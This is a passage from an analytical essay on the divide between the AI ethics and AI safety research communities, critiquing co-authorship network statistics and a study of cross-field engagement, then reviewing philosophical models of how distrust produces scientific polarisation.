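Homophily is the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. They measured it at 83.1% overall. Among collaborations that involve a safety author, 73.5% are with another safety author, and the figure for ethics authors is 68.2%. It looks odd that the overall number is higher than both of its parts. The reason is that a link between a safety author and an ethics author counts against each community separately, but only once in the total. If there are $c$ such cross links, the community figures imply about $2.77c$ links within safety and $2.14c$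 within ethics, and so

$$\text{overall homophily} = \frac{2.77c + 2.14c}{2.77c + 2.14c + c} = \frac{4.91}{5.91} \approx 83.1\%$$

The numbers fit exactly, but only if the calculation puts every author in one of two groups. So Roytburg and Miller must have assigned the mixed half of their authors to one side or the other, presumably according to which way each author's keywords leaned. The definitions point to the same conclusion. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have shared a paper, because it would have given at least one of them a keyword from the other field's list, so every link across the divide has a mixed author on at least one end. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as the share of collaborations between people who focus exclusively on one subject, and that can't be right.

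The 83.1% figure is far higher than we would expect if community made no difference. Roytburg and Miller compared it with two null models, which are randomised versions of the data. One keeps every link in place and assigns the labels at random. The other keeps each author's number of links but randomises whom they connect to. If the two groups are about the same size, random labels would put roughly half of all links inside a group. Under either model, the chance of a figure as high as 83.1% is below 1%.

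This comparison makes the separation look somewhat stronger than it is, because an author's label comes from the same papers that create the links. Writing a fairness paper together makes both co-authors more likely to be labelled "ethics". Suppose there were no communities, and a coin toss decided whether each paper was about safety or ethics. If two co-authors had three papers each, including one they wrote together, each author's label would match the shared paper's three times out of four, so the two authors would match 62.5% of the time (9/16 + 1/16). Shuffling the labels removes this built-in agreement and gives a baseline of 50%, which is too low. The vague keywords have the opposite effect, because they wrongly label some ethics authors as safety authors. People in both communities do mostly write with their own side, but 83.1% is a rough figure.

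### How many steps apart

Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of author pairs with one member from each community were within five steps of each other, where co-authors are one step apart and people who only share a co-author are two. When they shuffled the community labels, the figure was 21.5%. They took this as confirmation that something impedes collaboration between the communities.

Their appendix gives the figures for pairs within each community too, and those make the gap look smaller.

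| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At three steps, cross-community pairs are the least connected, as expected if the communities kept apart. At five steps, an ethics author is more likely to reach a safety author than another ethics author. At seven steps, the difference between cross-community and same-community pairs is no longer statistically significant. Most of the shortfall at five steps seems to come from ethics authors being loosely connected to everyone, including each other. The average for same-community pairs, 19.3%, is also below the 21.5% benchmark, so by that standard the communities lack internal connections too.

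Ethics researchers come from law, philosophy, sociology and computer science, so they probably form smaller and more scattered groups than people who train models in large teams. That would produce this pattern even if neither side avoided the other.

### Whether the links are fragile

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connections between the two communities depend on very few people. They found the shortest chain of co-authors linking each safety author to each ethics author. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% were on 88.1%. They then removed the authors with the most co-authors from the network, 50 at a time.

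| Share of connecting chains that pass through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, nobody removed | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 1%, 50 authors removed | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% |
| Top 1%, 100 authors removed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Top 5%, nobody removed | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, 100 authors removed | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Top 5%, 200 authors removed | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

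Chains between the two communities still exist after the 100 best-connected authors are removed, and 81.8% of them run through the remaining members of the top 5% of bridging authors. In the newsletter *Closing the Gap*, bradleclerc misreads the table, writing that connectivity "drops to zero" without the top 1% of bridging authors. The zero is the share of remaining chains that run through that top 1%, about 46 of 4,564 authors. Those 46 are almost certainly among the 100 removed, in which case no remaining chain can run through them. The same zero appears in both null models.

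The 58.0% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. When the community labels are shuffled and every co-authorship link is left in place, the top 1% still carry 52.9% of the chains. Co-authorship networks have hubs, a few professors and team leaders who write with many others, and most short routes between any two groups will pass through them. Only about five percentage points have anything to do with safety and ethics. That difference is statistically significant, but it hardly supports the "extreme fragility" that Roytburg and Miller describe.

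They also write that connectivity collapses much faster in the real network than in the null models, but their table mostly shows the opposite. After 100 removals, the top 5% lose 6.3 points in the real network, compared with 8.9 in the null model with shuffled labels and 32.8 in the one with redrawn links.

Roytburg and Miller (2026) have since published the paper in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. The new abstract omits the sentence about removing a small number of authors, but the argument remains in the body. In the abstract, 5% of *papers* still account for more than 85% of the bridging connections. This appears to be a slip, because the figure in the table is for 5% of authors.

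When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, about 9% of the network, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. So well-connected authors write across the divide more often than others do. Losing many of them would leave the communities more separate, though losing three or four would probably make no visible difference.

### Where the papers appear

Ethics and safety researchers who never write together may still read each other's work or attend the same conferences. Silva found that 97.1% of safety papers and 65.8% of ethics papers appear at machine-learning and language-processing conferences. The share of ethics papers at the three specialist ethics conferences in Silva's data fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25.

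Safety papers appear at those ethics conferences about as often as AI papers in general do. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers (2.9%) were published there, but the conferences are small and publish just 2.5% of all the papers in Silva's collection. The low count therefore doesn't show that safety researchers avoid them.

The two communities meet at the same large conferences every year, where safety has been growing much faster than ethics. In 2020, safety accounted for 0.5% of accepted papers and ethics for roughly ten times that share. In 2025, safety pulled ahead, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. Silva found that only 8.8% of safety papers use any of the vocabulary of ethics research, such as "bias" or "fairness", to describe what can go wrong. The figure is low partly because Silva's definitions count most studies of social bias in language models as ethics.

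### Four ways of treating the other community

Co-authorship data can't show whether a paper ignores the other community, argues with it or learns from it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tried to find out by having a language model read the papers. Their ethics papers are the complete proceedings of AIES and FAccT since 2018. No peer-reviewed conference exists only for AI safety, so they took 383 safety papers from an earlier review and added papers from the websites of 35 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. Their October 2026 revision covers 3,555 papers, split almost evenly between ethics and safety.

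The language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. "Engagement" measures how directly a paper deals with the other field as a field, including its positions and priorities. "Integration" measures how far a paper brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. The two scores together define four engagement modes:

- *Disengagement* is low on both. The paper goes about its business as if the other field did not exist.
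- *Compartmentalised coexistence* is high on integration and low on engagement. The paper contains the concerns of both fields, but does not get into what the other field thinks.
- *Radical confrontation* is high on engagement and low on integration. The paper argues with the other field and takes little from it.
- *Critical bridging* is high on both.

The strict scoring rules give an ethics paper about alignment, a popular safety topic, the lowest engagement score unless it also discusses what safety researchers think. Some papers that don't engage with the other side still share its vocabulary by coincidence. One safety paper uses "alignment" for the angle between gradients (the quantities used to adjust a model during training), a meaning unrelated to human values.

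Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. That leaves 163, and the breakdown by field is lopsided.

| Engagement mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Bridging | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Confrontation | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| All three | 71 | 92 | 163 |

Papers that confront the other field make up 1.48% of all ethics papers and 0.34% of all safety papers. Among ethics papers that address safety, confrontation is narrowly the most common approach. Safety papers that address ethics are more likely to put the two sets of concerns side by side.

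To check the language model's judgments, humans independently scored 272 of the papers. Agreement was poor at first, with kappas of 0.48 and 0.38, but rose to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the final scores are decent, but they are a shaky basis for counting something this rare. If the model misclassified even 1% of the disengaged papers, another 34 papers would belong in the other three modes, which is more than the whole confrontation category.

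The 95.4% figure also lacks a baseline for how often two fields engage with each other when there is no rivalry. Computer vision papers rarely discuss the views of database researchers, for example, though nobody thinks the two fields are feuding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper can also score low because its topic is narrow and its author had no reason to bring the subject up. This problem is worse in their safety collection, which includes a lot of general machine-learning research. One paper, included under the heading of malicious deepfakes, presents a fast method of generating images and had little reason to engage with AI ethics as a field.

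### Shared and unshared problems

Researchers can ignore the other community and still work on its problems. To map the problems, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed 60 kinds of risk from ethics papers and 56 from safety papers, and made similar lists of remedies. One of them then read every title and abstract, in random order, and assigned each paper up to three categories. Nobody repeated this step independently, so the counts depend on one person's judgment.

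The ethics side is heavily concentrated on bias and fairness. The annotator used "bias in automated decision-making" 843 times, far more than any other risk, followed by the lack of good ways to measure fairness, at 319. The biggest safety category, at 282, is "suboptimal modeling choices", a problem any engineer might worry about. Misspecified goals and rewards appear 145 times, and AI-assisted design of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons 21 times.

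Each field studies some risks that the other barely covers. Ethics papers discuss software that manages workers, data collection without consent, the environmental burden on poorer places, and people who cannot challenge an automated decision. Safety papers discuss outsiders who tamper with a system's reward signal, AI that improves itself, secret collusion between AI systems, and models whose written reasoning does not match how they reached their answer.

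Seven problems turn up in both, usually from different angles.

| Problem | In ethics papers | In safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque models | Explanations that a person affected by a decision can understand and act on | Tracing a model's inner workings in order to monitor and control it |
| Misunderstood requirements | Breakdowns between people and systems, and biases that emerge in use | Mistakes about what a system should do or can do |
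| Weak benchmarks | Whether tests capture fair outcomes | Inflated scores, and missed dangerous abilities |
| Poor governance | Who is liable when something goes wrong | Keeping a system reliable throughout its life |
| Undisclosed training data | Copyright, and illegal or abusive material | What a model memorises and how well it generalises |
| Data that change after training | Systems that stop being fair | Systems that stop working well |
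| Malicious use | Unethical commands, and more recently jailbreaks | Jailbreaks and poisoned training data |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. In most of these rows, the two groups could conceivably use the same data and tools to study different questions.

Even disengaged ethics papers draw 17% of their categories from the safety list, and disengaged safety papers draw 28% of theirs from the ethics list. Among papers that do engage with the other field, the figures are 30% to 39% for ethics and 56% to 61% for safety. Confrontational papers draw about as much from the other field's list as bridging papers do, so researchers who attack the other field are at least dealing with its subject matter. The wording of papers in the two fields has also grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh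 warn that AI writing tools, which make everyone's prose more uniform, may explain some of this convergence.

Bridging papers mostly address values and governance and avoid engineering. The clearest example is adversarial robustness, a system's ability to keep working when given inputs designed to break it. None of the 59 bridging papers covers it, although safety researchers have studied it for years and some ethics papers address it too. The pattern is weaker for discrimination. Between 42% and 50% of papers in the three engaged modes cite it as a risk, compared with 35% of disengaged papers, but they are less likely to contribute a method for reducing it (18–25%, compared with 30%). These differences are not individually significant, and 59 papers is a small sample from which to infer a gap.

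The gap matters because the technical safeguards of one field can interfere with those of the other. Some methods that make language models less toxic also bias them against marginalised groups, according to a paper that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote. Another of their papers contains a proof that a system that must be both robust to attack and protective of private data is harder to train than one that needs only one of these properties. Someone who studies a single property won't come across the conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest joint studies of this kind as one way to bring the fields together.

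### Neglect in print, hostility elsewhere

The quarrel reported in the press rarely appears in the research papers. Of 3,555 papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 32 that confront the other side and more than 3,200 that never take it up. The 163 engaged papers are rarely dismissive. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recorded 1,254 instances in which one of these papers took a stance on a particular risk or remedy. The paper endorsed it in 71% of instances, added qualifications in 26%, and rejected it in 1.4% (17 instances).

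"Radical confrontation" is also a rather dramatic name for some of the papers in that category. It fits a few ethics papers, such as one that warns policymakers to beware of "speculative fiction masquerading as expertise". Another points out that AI has to work at all before it can be dangerous by working too well. One safety paper argues against building machines with a full moral sense and in favor of building stable ones. Another argues courteously, on philosophical grounds, that language models could hold beliefs after all. Confrontation is usually secondary in these papers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that much of it concerns how capable AI is rather than moral values.

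Ethics papers are still more than four times as likely to be confrontational as safety papers, and with 26 against 6 the difference is unlikely to be chance. But the sample can't show that ethics researchers are the aggressors, because the two sides argue in different places. FAccT and AIES welcome critical essays, so an ethics researcher can criticize the idea of superintelligence in a conference paper, which is counted. A safety researcher who thinks ethics research is shallow will more likely write a post on LessWrong. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts because the posts lack the usual publication data, and they acknowledge that they may have missed what happens on forums and social media. The safety papers that remain are technical, and a long attack on another field would look out of place in them.

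The omission hides hostility on the ethics side too. The sample leaves out Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL paper, which appeared in a journal it doesn't cover, along with Gebru's comments to *Wired*, Bender's to the BBC, and Brennan's reply to Torres, which is an essay. Nearly every exchange that made the two communities' dislike of each other well known falls outside the 3,555 papers. A fair comparison of the two sides' hostility would need forum posts, magazine essays and Twitter threads from both, scored on the same scale as the papers.

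## How distrust turns disagreement into fixed camps

A research community can split permanently even if all its members are honest, competent and looking at the same data. *Scientific Polarization* (2017), by the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and James Owen Weatherall, demonstrated this with a computer simulation in which the only flaw is that people trust a colleague's results less the more they disagree with that colleague. Polarisation here means that groups hold stable opposing beliefs although evidence is available to both.

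The dispute over Lyme disease is an example of distrust dividing researchers into camps. Allen Steere, the rheumatologist who identified the disease in the 1970s, began to worry in the early 1990s that doctors were using Lyme as a catch-all diagnosis and prescribing harmful courses of antibiotics. Angry patients sent him death threats. Most doctors agree with Steere, and controlled trials found no benefit from long-term antibiotics. A minority of doctors think the infection can persist, and point to studies in which macaques still tested positive after intensive treatment. Both sides read the same articles and want the patients to get better. But Steere's supporters think the minority are quacks, and the minority think Steere's supporters serve the interests of industry. Similarly, AI safety researchers accuse AI ethics researchers of denying what AI can do, and ethics researchers accuse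 safety researchers of working for the AI companies.

### A choice between two treatments

O'Connor and Weatherall adapted a model by the economists Bala and Goyal. Imagine a group of doctors who can prescribe either of two treatments. Treatment A works half the time, and everyone knows it. Treatment B is new, and it is either somewhat better than A or somewhat worse. It is in fact better, but the doctors don't know that. Each doctor has a credence, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely she thinks it is that B is better. The computer picks the starting credences at random and then repeats three steps:

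1. Each doctor gives a fixed number of patients the treatment she thinks is better.
2. All the doctors report their results to each other.
3. Each doctor revises her credence.

The doctors already know A's success rate, so they learn only from the results of B. If every doctor's credence that B is better falls below 0.5, they all stop prescribing it and the group stays wrong. If some doctors keep prescribing B, good results usually accumulate until everyone is almost certain that it is better. When the doctors trust each other completely, every simulation ends in one of these two ways, usually the second.

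### How a doctor discounts a colleague's report

O'Connor and Weatherall then made the doctors doubt each other. Say that Ian reports a result, $E$, to Jill, and $H$ is the hypothesis that B is better. Jill isn't sure that Ian really got this result, so she uses a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised for uncertain evidence:

$$P_f(H) = P_i(H \mid E)\,P_f(E) + P_i(H \mid \neg E)\,P_f(\neg E)$$

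The subscript $i$ marks her beliefs before the report and $f$ her beliefs after it. She works out what she would believe if the report were true and what she would believe if it were false, and averages the two according to how far she believes Ian. Her belief in the report depends on $d$, the gap between her credence and Ian's:

$$P_f(E) = 1 - \min(1,\, d \cdot m)\,(1 - P_i(E))$$

The mistrust factor $m$ controls how quickly trust falls as the gap $d$ grows. If $d$ is 0, Jill takes Ian's report as certain. Once $d \cdot m$ reaches 1, his report doesn't change how likely she thinks the result is.

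Putting the second formula into the first gives a simpler one:

$$P_f(H) = P_i(H) + \bigl(1 - \min(1,\, d \cdot m)\bigr)\,\bigl(P_i(H \mid E) - P_i(H)\bigr)$$

Jill travels only part of the distance she would travel if she trusted Ian completely, and that part is $1 - d \cdot m$.

### A worked example

Suppose treatment B works 60% of the time if it is the better treatment and 40% if it is the worse. Jill's credence that B is better is 0.30 and Ian's is 0.70. Ian gives B to ten patients and seven recover. This result has a 21.5% chance if B is better and a 4.2% chance if it is worse, so it is good evidence for B. If Jill trusted Ian completely, her credence would rise from 0.30 to 0.68.

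With a mistrust factor of 2, the gap of 0.4 makes $d \cdot m$ equal to 0.8, so Jill moves only a fifth of the way, to about 0.38. The longer formulas give the same answer. Before the report, she thought this result had a 9.4% chance, and now she is 27.5% confident that Ian really got it. She should be at 0.68 if he did and at 0.26 if he didn't, which gives a weighted average of 0.38.

Ian trusts his own result completely, so his credence rises to 0.92. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 0.40 to about 0.55. With a mistrust factor of 2, Jill ignores anyone whose credence is more than 0.5 away from hers, so she now ignores Ian. Her credence is still below 0.5, so she also keeps prescribing A and learns nothing from her own patients. Ian could treat a thousand more patients successfully without changing her mind. She would listen to him again only if a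 run of bad results brought his credence below about 0.88.

O'Connor and Weatherall give an example with a milder Ian, who starts at 0.60. Their figures fit a mistrust factor of 2. After seven successes in ten, he is at 0.88 and Jill is at 0.45, so the gap has grown here too, from 0.30 to 0.43. But it is still under 0.5, so Jill still gives his results some weight. If he reports another seven out of ten, their rule takes her to 0.503, and she starts prescribing B herself and trusting her own results. A mildly convinced colleague can persuade Jill with results that would not have persuaded her coming from a firmly convinced one. If real researchers behave at all like this, someone who is nearly certain that AI will kill everyone is a poor choice to present evidence of danger to a sceptic, however good the evidence is.

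### When the group agrees and when it splits

O'Connor and Weatherall ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. They varied the size of the group from 2 to 20, the number of patients per round from 1 to 100, the success rate of B from 50.1% to 80%, and the mistrust factor from 0 to 3. Overall, 40% of simulations ended with everyone accepting B, 10% with everyone wrongly preferring A, and 50% in a permanent split. They warn readers not to take these percentages too seriously, since other settings would have given different results. They also count a group as split if a single member holds out, so some of the 50% don't resemble two rival camps.

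The group can split only if the mistrust factor is above 1. Two doctors' credences can differ by at most 1, so with a factor of 1 or less everyone keeps at least a little influence on everyone else, and the group always agrees in the end. With a factor of 1, though, agreement took two to three times as long on average as with full trust. Above 1, some doctors can stop listening to others entirely. At 1.1, for example, a doctor with a credence of 0.04 ignores one with a credence of 0.99.

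More mistrust makes a split more likely and leaves more people with the false belief. Splits are less likely when B is a very good treatment, because strong results raise credences before the group can divide. With enough mistrust, though, the group splits almost every time even then. O'Connor and Weatherall tried other formulas for the decline in trust and got similar results, provided that influence disappears beyond some gap between two people's credences. If some influence always remains, the group does eventually agree, though it may take so long that the difference hardly matters.

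In a harsher version of the model, Jill can become so suspicious that she expects Ian to mislead her, and his evidence in favor of B makes her less confident in it. O'Connor and Weatherall call this "anti-updating". If Ian had a credence of 0.90 and reported seven successes in ten trials, Jill's credence would fall from 0.30 to 0.26. Splits are slightly more common in this version, and more people usually end up wrong. People do something similar when they take every new warning from an AI company as further proof of hype, or every new criticism from AI ethics researchers as further proof that the critics don't understand the technology.

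### How unrelated beliefs become bundles

People who disagree about one subject often disagree about others that have nothing to do with it. Americans who doubt climate science, for example, also tend to think that widespread gun ownership carries few risks. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, asked whether distrust alone could produce such bundles of belief. They gave each doctor two unrelated choices to make at once, and based trust on both. If Jill's two credences are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and Ian's are $q_1$ and $q_2$, the gap between them is

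$$d = \sqrt{(p_1 - q_1)^2 + (p_2 - q_2)^2}$$

Suppose Jill and Ian are 0.4 apart on each of two questions, with a mistrust factor of 2 as before. If Jill judged Ian on one question at a time, she would give his evidence on each a fifth of its full weight. When she judges him on both together, the distance between them is 0.57, and she ignores his evidence on both. She would also ignore his evidence on the second question if they agreed perfectly about it but were 0.5 apart on the first.

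As mistrust increased, the simulated groups became more likely to split on both questions, and the two splits tended to divide the doctors in the same way. Weatherall and O'Connor also ran simulations in which doctors decided whom to trust separately for each question. When trust instead depended on both questions, doctors ended up listening to the same people about everything, and their beliefs were always more strongly correlated. With very high mistrust, the groups broke into four camps, one for each combination of beliefs. Adding a third question gave the same pattern, though it was usually weaker.

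In another version, half the doctors begin certain that the first treatment is better and half that it is worse, and none of them ever change their minds. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that this fixed belief could equally stand for a social identity, such as a political party. New beliefs tend to line up with the identity, but which side gets which belief is a matter of chance. In that case, nothing in the identity would explain the belief.

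The bundling depends on how people add up their disagreements. Weatherall and O'Connor note that if people judged each other by the belief on which they were closest, each new topic would be another chance to find common ground. An AI ethics researcher and an AI safety researcher who disagree about extinction but agree about independent audits could trust each other under that rule, but might not under the simulation's rule.

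### Whether the AI camps are bundles of this kind

We don't know whether AI researchers' beliefs come in such bundles. Some people, such as Marcus, fit neither camp, and many of the beliefs go together for good reasons. Someone who expects superhuman AI within five years has reason to worry about losing control of it and to think that the errors of today's systems won't last. A correlation between those beliefs would be evidence of consistency, but only weak evidence about trust.

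A better test would use logically unrelated beliefs, such as how much water data centres use and whether a model can hide its intentions from the people testing it. If the two communities disagreed on both questions, distrust would explain this better than logic. A survey could check this fairly cheaply.

The simulation's starting conditions also differ from those of the AI communities. Weatherall and O'Connor's doctors belong to one group, begin with random beliefs and see all of each other's results. AI ethics and AI safety have separate origins and mostly separate literatures. A researcher who has never read the other side's papers isn't discounting them out of distrust. Shared conferences and reading lists might reduce that separation, but they would do little to persuade someone who disbelieves a paper because of who wrote it.

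### Merton on battles for status

Unlike the simulated doctors, researchers have pride. The American sociologist Robert Merton described what this leads to in a 1959 talk at a world congress of sociology. He published the talk in Spanish as *El conflicto social en torno a los estilos de la obra sociologica* (Merton, 1961). The English text, "Social Conflict over Styles of Sociological Work", is a chapter of his book *The Sociology of Science*.

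Merton saw the same sequence in many quarrels among sociologists. One side attacks, the other counterattacks, and they grow further apart. Because the quarrel is public, it becomes a contest for status more than a search for truth. Merton asked how many sociologists had ever publicly admitted a mistake as a result of such a quarrel. Each side then starts responding to a stereotype of the other. For example, Latin American sociologists thought of North Americans as mere head-counters, while other sociologists were known as incurable speculators.

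Merton thought these stereotypes had some basis but were self-confirming. People saw in the other side's work mainly what the stereotype led them to expect, so they lost any reason to study it properly and only skimmed it for ammunition. The growing number of publications made this worse, because nobody could read everything and the work that might have corrected the stereotype was the easiest to skip. Researchers on dietary salt, for example, have been more likely to cite papers that agree with their own. The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in support of a claim its authors reject, which is hard to explain if the drafters had read it carefully.

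Merton also explained why such quarrels are so hard to stop. A psychiatrist doesn't return a patient's insults because her professional role forbids it, but researchers argue as equals in front of other equals, so they answer contempt with contempt. Both camps may call those who refuse to take sides mere eclectics, renegades or cowards. This would explain why Bristow and colleagues did not name the researchers who had helped them.

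Merton thought many of these quarrels were really about resources. Two kinds of research that don't contradict each other can still compete for money, attention and students. The most common complaint was that other sociologists studied trivial things while war and poverty threatened everyone. Merton replied that a subject that looks trivial can lead to an important finding. Charles II laughed at natural philosophers for trying to weigh air, and Galileo's contemporaries thought rolling balls down slopes was a waste of time when he could have been improving ships. Geneticists study fruit flies because they are convenient, not out of any special interest in the flies.

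A biased court program can teach us how any system goes wrong when it pursues a poor proxy for what people want. This is a good answer to a safety researcher who thinks the program is too small a subject. The same argument supports safety researchers who study toy models that will never hurt anyone. But it is an incomplete defence of AI ethics. Ethics researchers study the court program partly because it harms defendants, and their work would be worth doing even if it taught us nothing about other systems.

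Merton based his account on reports about sociology in twelve countries and called it provisional and speculative. He gave no figures for how often disputes follow this course. He also thought conflict could be useful. A fashionable approach attracts the best newcomers, leaving unpopular approaches with fewer talented people, fewer successes and even less appeal. Loud complaints, even exaggerated ones, can interrupt this cycle.

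### The case for letting a disagreement last

In the simulation with full trust, a few unlucky early results can reach everyone at once, so everyone gives up on B and the group gets stuck on the worse treatment. Zollman (2007) supports a stronger version of Merton's point, that a scientific community is sometimes more reliable when its members know less about each other's results. If fewer people hear the misleading results, some will keep testing B. However, a more reliable community takes longer to reach the right answer.

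The history of stomach ulcers shows the danger of settling a question too early. Two bacteriologists suggested in 1875 that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist, Palmer, examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. He had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly, but his study convinced nearly everyone. For about twenty years hardly anyone looked again, and the Greek authorities fined a doctor who was treating ulcers with antibiotics. Robin Warren finally saw the bacterium in 1979. Barry Marshall drank a solution of it, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics, and the two men won the Nobel Prize in 2005. Palmer's readers had behaved sensibly, since his study was much larger than anything on the other side, but the field would have done better if more of them had stubbornly kept looking for bacteria.

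The same could be true of AI, where two communities that don't listen to each other much are at least unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. If safety researchers had all accepted in 2021 that language models merely string words together, fewer of them might have been ready for what the models could do by 2026. If ethics researchers had all moved to studying superintelligence in 2023, fewer people would have been checking what lenders, employers and courts were doing with ordinary software.

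But Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) argue that having fewer links helps only under some conditions, and that a real community usually can't tell whether it meets them. They are more confident in the broader idea that a community benefits from a temporary variety of approaches. Wu and O'Connor (*How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, 2023) add that whatever maintains this variety can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

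In one version of Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations, raising the mistrust factor from 0 to about 0.7 slightly increased the number of true beliefs, probably because it slowed the group down. At that level everyone still has some influence on everyone else. Above it, the number of true beliefs fell sharply. O'Connor and Weatherall accept that stubborn people can help a community by continuing to test an unpromising theory, but not if they never change their minds in response to evidence from people they distrust. Marshall and Warren were useful to medicine because other doctors eventually repeated their studies and believed the results.

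### Whether polarisation can be rational

O'Connor and Weatherall think it is reasonable for the doctors in their model to judge people by their beliefs, though they don't call it fully rational. If an uncle who believes that quartz in the ground aligns his aura also says he can prove that a politician had 46 journalists killed, it makes sense to doubt the documents he offers as proof.

Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the bolder claim in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that people's politics can diverge predictably without either side being irrational. He begins with friends from his youth who kept getting into trouble after he had stopped. He went to a liberal city, many of them stayed in conservative towns, and their politics diverged. He doesn't believe he was the only rational one.

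On the standard theory of rational belief, people can't expect their own opinions to move in a particular direction. If they expect the evidence to make them more confident, they should be more confident already. Dorst argues that models based on different levels of trust have the same limit. In these models, a better-informed outsider can predict that two people will diverge, but the two people can't. In real life, people often can predict how their own views will diverge. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between graduate study at Oxford and at Harvard, and could have foreseen that the choice would affect his view of a technical question about language on which the two departments differed. A student choosing today between a group that studies fairness and a group that studies alignment could probably make a similar prediction about their own view of existential risk.

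Dorst's solution is that evidence can be ambiguous, meaning it is hard to know how to respond to it. He uses a puzzle in which you try to complete a word with missing letters, without knowing whether any word fits. If you find one, you can be certain that a word fits. If you don't, you can't tell whether there is no word or you missed it, so your confidence should stay fairly close to where it was.

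Suppose that half of a set of word puzzles have a solution and you find half of the solutions. You will be certain that a solution exists for a quarter of the puzzles. If you knew exactly how good you were, your confidence would drop to 33% on the others and still average 50% overall. If you don't know how good you are and your confidence drops only to 47%, the average rises to about 60%. Over many puzzles, you can predict that you will become too confident that solutions exist, even though trying each puzzle was a sensible way to find out.

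Dorst thinks arguments work similarly. People find it easier to spot flaws in arguments against what they already believe. Finding a flaw is clear evidence against an argument, but failing to find one is ambiguous. A safety researcher who looks hard for mistakes in criticism of AI forecasts will find some, and so will an ethics researcher who looks hard for mistakes in the forecasts. Even if both are right about every mistake they find, their views will move further apart.

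This might encourage the two communities to think better of each other, but it doesn't make either of them correct. Dorst himself says that a series of sensible steps can lead people predictably away from the truth. His proofs show only that rational polarisation is possible, and he claims only that it plausibly plays a part in real disputes. A person who tried hundreds of word puzzles and then saw the answers would learn how often they miss a word, and the ambiguity would shrink. But nobody can look up whether AI will cause human extinction, so ambiguity of this kind could last a long time in the AI dispute.

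### Where the simulations don't apply

Weatherall and O'Connor describe their work as "how possibly" modelling, which looks for the minimal conditions that could produce a phenomenon. They have shown that distrust would be enough to create opposed camps, but not that it created any particular pair of camps. Different funders, disciplines or values could have produced the same division in AI. There is some experimental evidence that people behave a little like the simulated doctors. Weatherall and O'Connor cite a 2019 study by Marks and colleagues, who found that people were less willing to trust someone with a good record on an academic task if they thought that person's politics differed from theirs. But the study doesn't measure the mistrust factor among AI researchers, and the simulations give very different results for factors of 0.7 and 2.

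One could estimate how distrust affects researchers' judgment of evidence by showing people from both communities the same finding, with the authors' affiliation assigned at random, and comparing how much the finding shifts their opinion under each affiliation. Experiments like this could help test most claims about distrust in AI.

The simulations also assume that everyone is honest, which isn't always true. In 1954 the tobacco companies set up a committee, supposedly to research the health effects of smoking, and used it to spread misleading results. O'Connor and Weatherall discuss a model by Holman and Bruner in which one researcher is biased in this way, and the others do better if they can learn to ignore him. So an ethics researcher who discounts a company's report on the safety of its own product may be right to do so. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that researchers should be wary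 of sources whose results persistently differ from most other people's, which is harder than checking whether someone shares your beliefs but much less likely to split a community. For AI companies, this would mean checking how accurate their earlier reports turned out to be.

Finally, the doctors in the simulation all want the same thing, so it does not cover the part of the AI dispute that concerns values. The doctors can also keep testing the treatment. AI researchers can likewise test repeatedly how often a system makes mistakes, what it can do, or whether a safeguard works, and distrust could easily stop one side from learning from the other's results. But extinction would happen only once, so researchers who disagree about its probability have few direct results to share. They could trust each other completely and still disagree for years.

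## How the rivalry affects which problems get studied

Distrust can do damage even before there are results to dispute, because it also affects which questions researchers choose. In AI this could happen in three ways. A topic can become associated with one camp, so researchers in the other avoid it. Funders and employers can recruit mainly from the side they know. Leading figures can discourage newcomers from studying a subject, sometimes just by being famous.

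All of these gaps look a lot like ordinary specialisation. Safety researchers publish almost nothing about software that manages warehouse workers, but heart surgeons also publish almost nothing about teeth, and nobody attributes that to hostility towards dentists. Before blaming the rivalry, we need some evidence that researchers avoided a problem because of who else was working on it.

### A taboo in climate policy

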